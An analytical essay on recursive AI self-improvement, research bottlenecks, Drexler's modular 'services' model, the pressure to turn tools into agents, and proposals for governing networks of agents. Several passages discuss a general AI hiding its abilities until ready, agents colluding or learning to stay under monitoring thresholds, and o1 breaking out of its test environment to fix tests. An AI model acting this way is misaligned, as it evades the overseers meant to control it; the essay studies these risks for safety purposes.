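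How quickly the system improves itself also depends on how it makes its modules. If it has a fixed set, improving one module may not help the rest. A system that builds its own modules can get better at building them, which can improve all its other skills. If the system uses a single learning method, a better version of that method can improve its performance in every subject it is used for.

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that is asked for a better way of storing and retrieving memories, and finds one. It can use the new method itself, so it works on the next problem with a better memory. An AI asked to write a chess program, by contrast, gets the program but is otherwise unchanged. If a thousand modules shared the old memory method, they could all switch to the new one.

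### Between a standstill and an explosion

Feedback of this kind need not lead to rapid growth. Yudkowsky compares it with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases new ones. After 10,000 rounds, an average of 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one makes the total about 400 times larger, while an average of 0.9994 leaves only about a quarter of 1% of the original number. Yudkowsky infers that a self-improving AI will almost certainly either stall or "go foom" (improve explosively), since anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Both of his examples of self-improving software stalled. A compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, can make itself perhaps 50% faster, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then ran out of useful changes.

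The range in between is wider than Yudkowsky suggests. Suppose that an ability y grows at the rate

dy/dt = y<sup>p</sup>.

If p is 1, each doubling takes the same time. If p is greater than 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and y becomes infinite in a finite time. If p is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the last (about 1.4 times as long when p is one half), so y keeps growing but never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky doubts that such equations can describe a real self-improving AI. If he is right, they also can't show that gradual growth is unlikely.

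Yudkowsky's better evidence comes from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the last steps towards them didn't take evolution longer than the earlier ones. This suggests that returns had not begun to diminish sharply by the human level, but it is weak evidence about what happens far beyond that level.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, expects growth to slow. He argues that rapid growth in the past is a poor guide to the future. In 1960, when the world's population was growing ever faster, one model implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the United States, $1 billion of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less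 than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, although research on them became 18 times less productive, because companies spent far more on it.

The ideas that Thorstad says are getting harder to find would be just as hard for an AI to find, but many more AIs might be looking. Suppose that every doubling of AI ability also doubles the amount of research done each month. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take 75% as long, but if it needs three times as much, it will take 50% longer. The examples of drugs and chips show that the research needed for each improvement tends to rise, but we can't tell from them whether it would rise faster than the supply of AI researchers.

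Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. Whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. An extra 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit, so neither side can show that it is "really" growing linearly or exponentially. It is more useful to measure something definite, such as how long a system takes to finish a given piece of research.

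Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may do little to prevent a more modest advance, so his case is much weaker against a superintelligence that arrives over a decade or two.

### Ten stages of research

Thorstad also relies on bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole can never be more than ten times as fast. Suppose that AI research has ten stages, such as collecting data, writing code and running experiments, and that they take equal time and follow one another. If an AI makes k of them ten times faster, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

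1 / ((1 − k/10) + k/100).

| Stages made ten times faster | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 times |
| 5 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 5.3 times |
| 10 | 10 times |

An AI that excels at only one stage of self-improvement barely speeds up the whole process, and most of the gain comes when the last stage is improved. Once nine of ten stages are faster, the tenth takes up more than half of the total time, and speeding it up too nearly doubles the overall speed. The pace of self-improvement therefore depends on how many stages the AI can speed up.

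A tool-builder could try to make a specialist for whichever stage was slowest. This might reduce the time spent writing code, but not the time spent waiting for a factory to make more chips. Bensinger calculates that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do more than a century of thinking in an hour, but notes that it might still have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator.

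Integrating modules adds a stage to a system's development. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor argues that engineers would need a long period of trial and error to make many specialised subsystems work well together, without one dominating the rest or holding them up. If every new version of a module forces the system to adjust the controller and the other modules, integration could become the bottleneck. Standard inputs and outputs would reduce this work, since the system could then replace one module without changing the others.

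An improver can sometimes shorten a stage that it can't speed up. For example, it doesn't have to run an experiment whose result it can predict.

### Improvement spread over many services

A system of modules can improve itself recursively without any one program rewriting itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI research being automated one task at a time. One service might propose designs, another write the code and a third test it. Developers then use the results to build better services, including better research services.

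Drexler sees practical advantages in keeping development apart from use. A translation service would gain little from also being an AI developer. The development system can use far more computing power than the service needs, and can learn from every copy at once, as when a carmaker collects data from millions of miles of driving a day. (Drexler also thinks this arrangement would be easier to control.)

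This is a strong answer to the growth objection because it holds even if ability consists of many separate improvements. Progress in AI technology as a whole helps produce further progress, just as better machine tools help factories make better machine tools.

Fast improvement would reproduce only part of Bostrom's scenario, in which one project also leaves the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky noticed that most critics doubted that growth would be fast, while Hanson doubted that it would be local, meaning concentrated in one project. If hundreds of companies sell, copy and improve each other's research services, progress could be very fast without any of them getting far ahead. A company that kept its best services to itself could gain a larger lead, but it would lose the money and ideas that come from sharing them.

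### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they carry the experiments out. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 carried it out. Each run could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

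Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40. The 2.3 figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and excludes one task that the model refused to do. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

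Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency in using computing to reach a given result has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the models are improving much more slowly at reaching results that were out of reach before.

Even a large gain at this stage has a limited effect on the whole project. If experiments take up half of a research project's time, making them 2.3 times as efficient makes the project about 1.4 times as fast.

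The tasks were also easier to score than much real research. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the models could not see how their work would be scored, and the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

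None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The models mostly adjusted or combined known methods. The human experts did too, so this is not evidence that people are more original. But the finding does mean that the trend rests on fairly shallow improvements, and progress could slow if these run out.

TasteVal also tested whether dividing the work between two agents made a difference. When Opus 4.8 both chose the experiments and wrote the code, it was about as efficient as when a separate coding agent did the programming, and it cost about half as much. Splitting the work into modules therefore brought no obvious gain here, though both roles used versions of the same model and neither was a true specialist.

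Choosing which problems to work on is a different stage, which TasteVal does not cover. In 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The right answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts therefore disagree fairly often about which research is worth doing, so progress at this stage is harder to measure, and a model with better judgement than the experts could get a low score.

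When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research taste alone could drive runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that research at the leading companies would improve at the same rate as their small tasks. Research at those companies uses far more chips and often lacks a quick way to score results.

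### Computing power as a bottleneck

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers several possible bottlenecks in AI research. A shortage of human labour could slow the research if AI can do only some of the work. A shortage of data could also slow it, as could a shortage of computing power for experiments, for training new models or for running the AI systems that do the research.

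A shortage matters less if something else can make up for it. If a company doubles its number of AI researchers but not its chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. The extra researchers add little unless they help choose more informative experiments. TasteVal suggests that good choices can replace some computing power, but it doesn't show how much.

The evidence is mixed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. The paper also cites a model of software and hardware research in which an explosion is possible even though some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation spreads quickly enough. In terms of the ten stages, the improver keeps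 reaching new stages before the old bottlenecks can hold it back for long. According to the paper, productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close.

Other models leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI researchers could replace human ones if the stock of chips stayed fixed. It counts only the computing power that runs those researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would stop the process.

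Separate modules make the shortage worse. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules and discovers a training method that would improve all of them. If training each module takes a day and the system can train ten at a time, upgrading them all takes 100 days. If it discovers a better method after 30 days, 700 modules will not yet have been trained with the first one.

The controller could shorten the wait by first upgrading the modules that do AI research. If there were only ten of these, they would be ready after one day and could start looking for the next improvement. The system might then get better at AI research very quickly while its legal, medical and psychological modules stayed months behind.

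## Would a system of specialists be as dangerous as a single mind?

Even if a controller and its specialists outperformed people in virtually every field, they might not be dangerous in the way Bostrom's machine is. His machine is dangerous because it pursues a goal of its own, and a collection of programs that translate, predict protein structures and design bridges may have no such goal. Defenders of the modular reply usually also want to conclude that such a system could be catastrophic, but their answer to the critics of superintelligence can weaken the case for fearing it.

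### Drexler's safe specialists

Eric Drexler, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this thought into a safety strategy. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a difficult situation in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and companies will use them anyway. (MDL stands for "minimum description length", a measure of how short a program is.) His plan has four steps:

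1. Have the AI write the smallest program that can still learn well. Such a program has little room for facts about the world or plans for acting in it. It would leave out vocabulary, for example, because a list of words takes up a lot of space and a good learner can pick it up later, as babies do.
2. Make several copies of this program and teach each one a single speciality. One might learn to design aircraft without learning anything about politics.
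3. Return each specialist to its starting state after every task, so that it cannot build up other knowledge over time.
4. Link the specialists into a system that can do larger jobs.

Drexler's main example is an engineering system. One specialist discusses the requirements with the customer in words and sketches, and another turns them into a physical specification. Others propose designs, test them in simulation and store the best in a catalogue. The system improves with use because the catalogue grows, but the specialists that design the product never need information about the customer.

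Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies the idea to a whole economy of AI services. It relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Bostrom used the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a machine might equally have a very limited one. A superb translator may need to know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, but money and power are of no use to it because its task ends once the text is translated.

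Many small goals also don't have to add up to one large one. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents, and that some services can work against each other. One might propose plans while another looks for faults in them, and a user could consult either. Services that only turn an input into an output, and do not change in response to each other, could not negotiate a secret deal.

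A common worry is that an AI told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research consists of many different jobs, so there is little reason to give them all to one system. Separate systems could suggest experiments, check them and compare their costs, while doctors, patients and regulators kept the decisions they make now.

If Drexler is right, a superintelligence could meet Bostrom's definition without wanting anything. But people might build something other than the system he describes. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the services would make dangerous agents easier to create. He expects somebody to create one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that people will already have superintelligent advice and security systems by then, so the agent's abilities won't give it a decisive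 advantage.

### When the controller makes the plans

A controller that passes a document to a translator and returns the result has no long-term goal. But if a company tells its controller to increase profits over the next ten years, and lets it choose actions, watch the results and revise its plans, then that controller is an agent, whatever its parts are like.

The controller might ask one specialist which officials approve factory permits, another what kind of message would persuade them, and a third when they are likely to be too busy to read the details. Each specialist answers a limited question and then stops. Only the controller has the ten-year goal, and it decides what to ask next. Resetting the specialists would make no difference if the controller kept a record of their answers. Drexler warned in a 2015 report that a combination of safe specialists could have "effectively unconstrained"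 abilities.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a system that only gives advice could lead to the same result. If someone asks it for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the system itself. It may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. The system could recommend this without wanting freedom. Its owners could rule out such plans, but might then have to accept a worse one.

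Drexler argues that people can use a machine's ideas without giving it control. Missile defence and high-speed trading leave no time for human approval, but long-term strategy usually does. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer several excellent options. Drexler expects senior officials and executives to keep the final decision for themselves because they will not want to lose their authority.

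This protects them only if they can judge the options. If a president must choose among three economic plans that no human economist fully understands, the choice may depend mostly on how the machine describes them. Drexler recommends training advisers to predict the results of each option, without rewarding them for persuading people to accept it. He concedes that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing.

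### The pressure to remove people

The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose out to agents, for two reasons.

The economic reason is that a person who has to approve every decision slows the system down, and a rival that leaves out the person avoids the delay. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the person on the other team had made a mistake.

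Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do what a tool does by giving an answer and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it learns when not to act. An agent can also seek out the information it needs most. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after it played against itself and could try positions that were not in those games.

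The argument about intelligence is less worrying than it sounds, because much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the computer. A network doesn't need a goal in the outside world to choose which part of a photograph to examine or which examples to study next. Similarly, AlphaGo experimented by making moves in a board game. The economic argument applies much more directly to the kind of agent that Bostrom fears.

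Events since then have mostly supported the economic argument. The leading AI companies now sell agents that can work for hours without supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build such agents because customers want them, and that training on harder problems tends to give models more initiative. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. o1 took this initiative to complete an assigned task, so the case is only weak evidence that a model would pursue a goal of its own.

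Drexler's services always included agents with limited tasks, so a coding agent that stops when the program works is consistent with his view. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important. The disagreement is about whether people will also build agents with open-ended goals, and how much power they will give those agents.

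The blogger Scott Alexander considered both sides in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the 2019 report. Alexander found Drexler's main idea sensible and compared it with physical machines. A human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Alexander had three doubts, however:

- Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need general common sense. Drexler thinks a system could have this without being an agent, but Alexander was not sure.
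- Agents might be easier to train than services. If developers trained AI systems in simulated worlds, much as evolution shaped us, the systems might develop drives of their own.
- Thinking well may require a system to choose what to look at, what to read and whose advice to seek, and it may be hard to separate those choices from agency.

Alexander expected there to be pressure to build agents eventually and did not understand why Drexler disagreed, but reached no firm conclusion.

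The comparison with cars and cranes now fits poorly, because one language model can translate, write programs and give medical advice. The same model can also answer a single question for one customer and spend a day managing files for another, so whether it is a service or an agent depends partly on what users connect it to and how long they let it run.

### Harm without a general mind

A system does not need to be generally intelligent to be dangerous. In Armstrong's model, the social specialist was more powerful than the generalist. A reader of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* compared the specialist to Hitler, because it would be very good at gaining power over people but stupid about what to do next. The reader added that a purely narrow tool becomes this sort of intelligence as soon as a person uses it, because the person supplies the missing general ability. Others said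 that somebody would eventually misuse tools that design weapons or viruses.

Armstrong still thought general systems had the most potential to go wrong. A narrow system can try only one way of taking over, while a general one can search for others. If each approach has a 1% chance of working, a system that can try 100 independent approaches has a 63% chance of success. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because a failed attempt would put people on their guard.

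One reader asked whether a narrow system could also protect us by stopping every dangerous AI. The reply was that a program able to do this could probably destroy a country's computer systems too, so governments and terrorists would want it.

Narrow systems can also do harm while working as their owners intended. Drexler worries about services that people enjoy but that harm them, and mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot that its developers trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. Alexander describes a related concern of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that computers can more easily maximise something measurable, such as clicks or profits, than something vague, such as a website's real value to its readers. Better AI might therefore strengthen the companies that care only about the measurable goal.

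These dangers do not depend on any version of the modular reply, since one powerful specialist could be enough. But they differ from the danger Bostrom describes. If the main danger is a criminal with a virus-design program, access to the program matters most. Giving the program better goals would help only if it could recognise and refuse a criminal's request.

### Could specialists defeat a generalist?

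The competition objection makes Bostrom's scenario somewhat less worrying. In an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel argues that even a fairly good general intelligence would lose to specialists that give up some abilities to maximise others. In 2017 he thought this was already happening to people, as neural networks took over particular tasks. "It's the generalists who are being replaced," he wrote. General AI models have since overtaken specialised ones in some fields, including competition mathematics, so the trend he described is no longer clear.

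A sceptic can also argue that the world will be much stronger by the time a superintelligence arrives. A modern army could have conquered Europe in 1800, but today it would face other modern armies. If many governments and companies already had superhuman programs for strategy, security and research, a new general system might be only slightly more capable than the people using them.

The usual reply is that the general system can use specialists too. If both sides have the same program for finding security flaws, that program gives neither an advantage. Kaura adds that people will be worse at using what the specialists produce. People can combine the results of a few programs, but some problems are so complex that they will want a more powerful system to interpret them. Kaura thinks that once such a system exists, specialists used by people will no longer be effective competitors.

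This reply depends on the general system having access to equally good specialists. A government might keep its best security programs secret, or have a thousand times as many chips to run them on. For this reason, Drexler suggests giving defensive systems far more resources. The government's advantage would shrink if the general system could steal a copy of the programs or write its own.

Kaura argues that we would not know which specialists we needed, because we might not understand what the general system was planning. It might also hide its abilities until it was ready. A specialist that takes six months to train is of little use to a defender if the attack takes a week. But if people noticed the danger early, they could cut off the system's computing power before it had any specialists.

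The remaining question is which side combines the results better. Suppose a general system and a committee of people consult the same specialists and get answers within a minute. If the system then needs one more minute to decide and the committee needs two hours, the system can make about 60 decisions for each of the committee's. This would matter a great deal in a cyberattack but much less in a dispute over building a power station, where construction takes years. A capable system may still coordinate badly. GPT-5, for example, delegated too much work to a weaker model.

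People could make up for their own slowness by using a general system to direct the defence. They would then need to trust that system, so the competition objection would no longer avoid the problem of controlling a general AI.

A commenter on Kaura's post proposed that many AI systems might keep each other in check. Those that shared ideas would improve faster than those that worked alone, so a badly behaved system would face a large and capable alliance. Kaura answered that members might cooperate only until they saw a chance to exploit the others. Even a stable alliance could be bad for people if its members had similar flaws in their values. A majority of humans can cooperate well and still treat a minority terribly. The commenter replied that groups of honest cooperators might outcompete groups with cheaters. That could make the alliance last longer, but it wouldn't make its members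 care about people outside it.

### General ability that nobody designed

In all these scenarios, somebody builds the controller. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a case in which nobody does. They suggest that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents with different owners and skills, which they call a "patchwork AGI".

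For example, agents with different tools can divide the work on a financial report, as in the experiments on financial analysis, and produce one that none of them could have produced alone. If thousands of agents can find, hire and pay each other, the network might gradually become able to do almost anything a person can.

Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage systems of specialists, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. Shared technical standards also make it easier for agents from different companies to exchange messages and use the same tools. The change could be sudden if someone introduced a much better way of assigning tasks, and it might not require a central controller. People could also be part of the network, doing physical or highly specialised jobs while the agents set the objectives.

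It could be hard to tell when this had happened, since there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose checking whether groups of agents regularly solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. They also suggest looking for stable groups that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

One of their reasons for expecting a patchwork has become weaker. They wrote that no single model was close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. The best models can now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. General ability may therefore arrive in single models first. But those models will still interact in large numbers, and most of the paper's safety proposals would apply to them too.

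The authors think a network might be easier to govern than a single mind, because people can observe and regulate the messages and payments between agents. They propose keeping agents in a controlled market with limited access to the outside world. Automatic "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly. The exact limits would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

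They combine these market rules with safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. If each of the four layers independently missed 10% of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 would get past them all. If they all missed the same 10%, the extra layers would add nothing. This is a serious concern if the agents and the systems that monitor them are copies of the same few models. Drexler's plan to have services check each other has the same weakness, because it relies on the services being different enough not to share mistakes or cooperate in secret.

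Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents in the market could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for certified agents. The paper also warns that a powerful group of people, or the network itself, might take over the central systems that enforce the rules. The current version, which draws on research from 2026, adds that organisations with better systems for coordinating agents could gain a disproportionate economic advantage.

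### Where goals and responsibility would lie

The different designs would require people to look for dangerous goals in different places.

| Design | Where a long-term goal could be | Who could be held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed toolbox | In the controller, or in the people who instruct it | Whoever built or runs the controller |
| Tool-builder | In the controller, or in a tool it has made | Whoever runs the system, even if no person approved the tool |
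| Single learning method | Anywhere in the trained network | Whoever trained the network or put it to use |
| Network of agents | In one agent, in a group of agents, or in none of them | Many developers, owners and users |

A fixed toolbox is the easiest to inspect, because its builders can record every request the controller makes. If the system is a tool-builder, they also have to check each new tool it makes. For example, a system trying to attract more customers might build an advertising agent and tell it to maximise sales, and that agent could keep pursuing sales after the original task had ended. A single trained network may have no separate part that contains its goals, so its developers have to study its behaviour and use imperfect methods to read its internal activity.

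A network of agents can cause harm even if none of them intends it. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, by reacting to the market. Each program may be following its owner's instruction to make a profit, while customers pay as much as they would if the sellers had formed a cartel.

When several agents cause harm together, it can be difficult to assign blame, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". If one agent finds a customer's medical records, another summarises them and a third sends the summary to an employer, each owner can say that their own agent did only a small part. Company law offers a partial solution, because a court can hold a firm liable without working out how much each employee contributed. But a group of agents that forms for one afternoon may have no legal identity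 and no money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every agent to have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and to pay a deposit before it takes on high-risk work.
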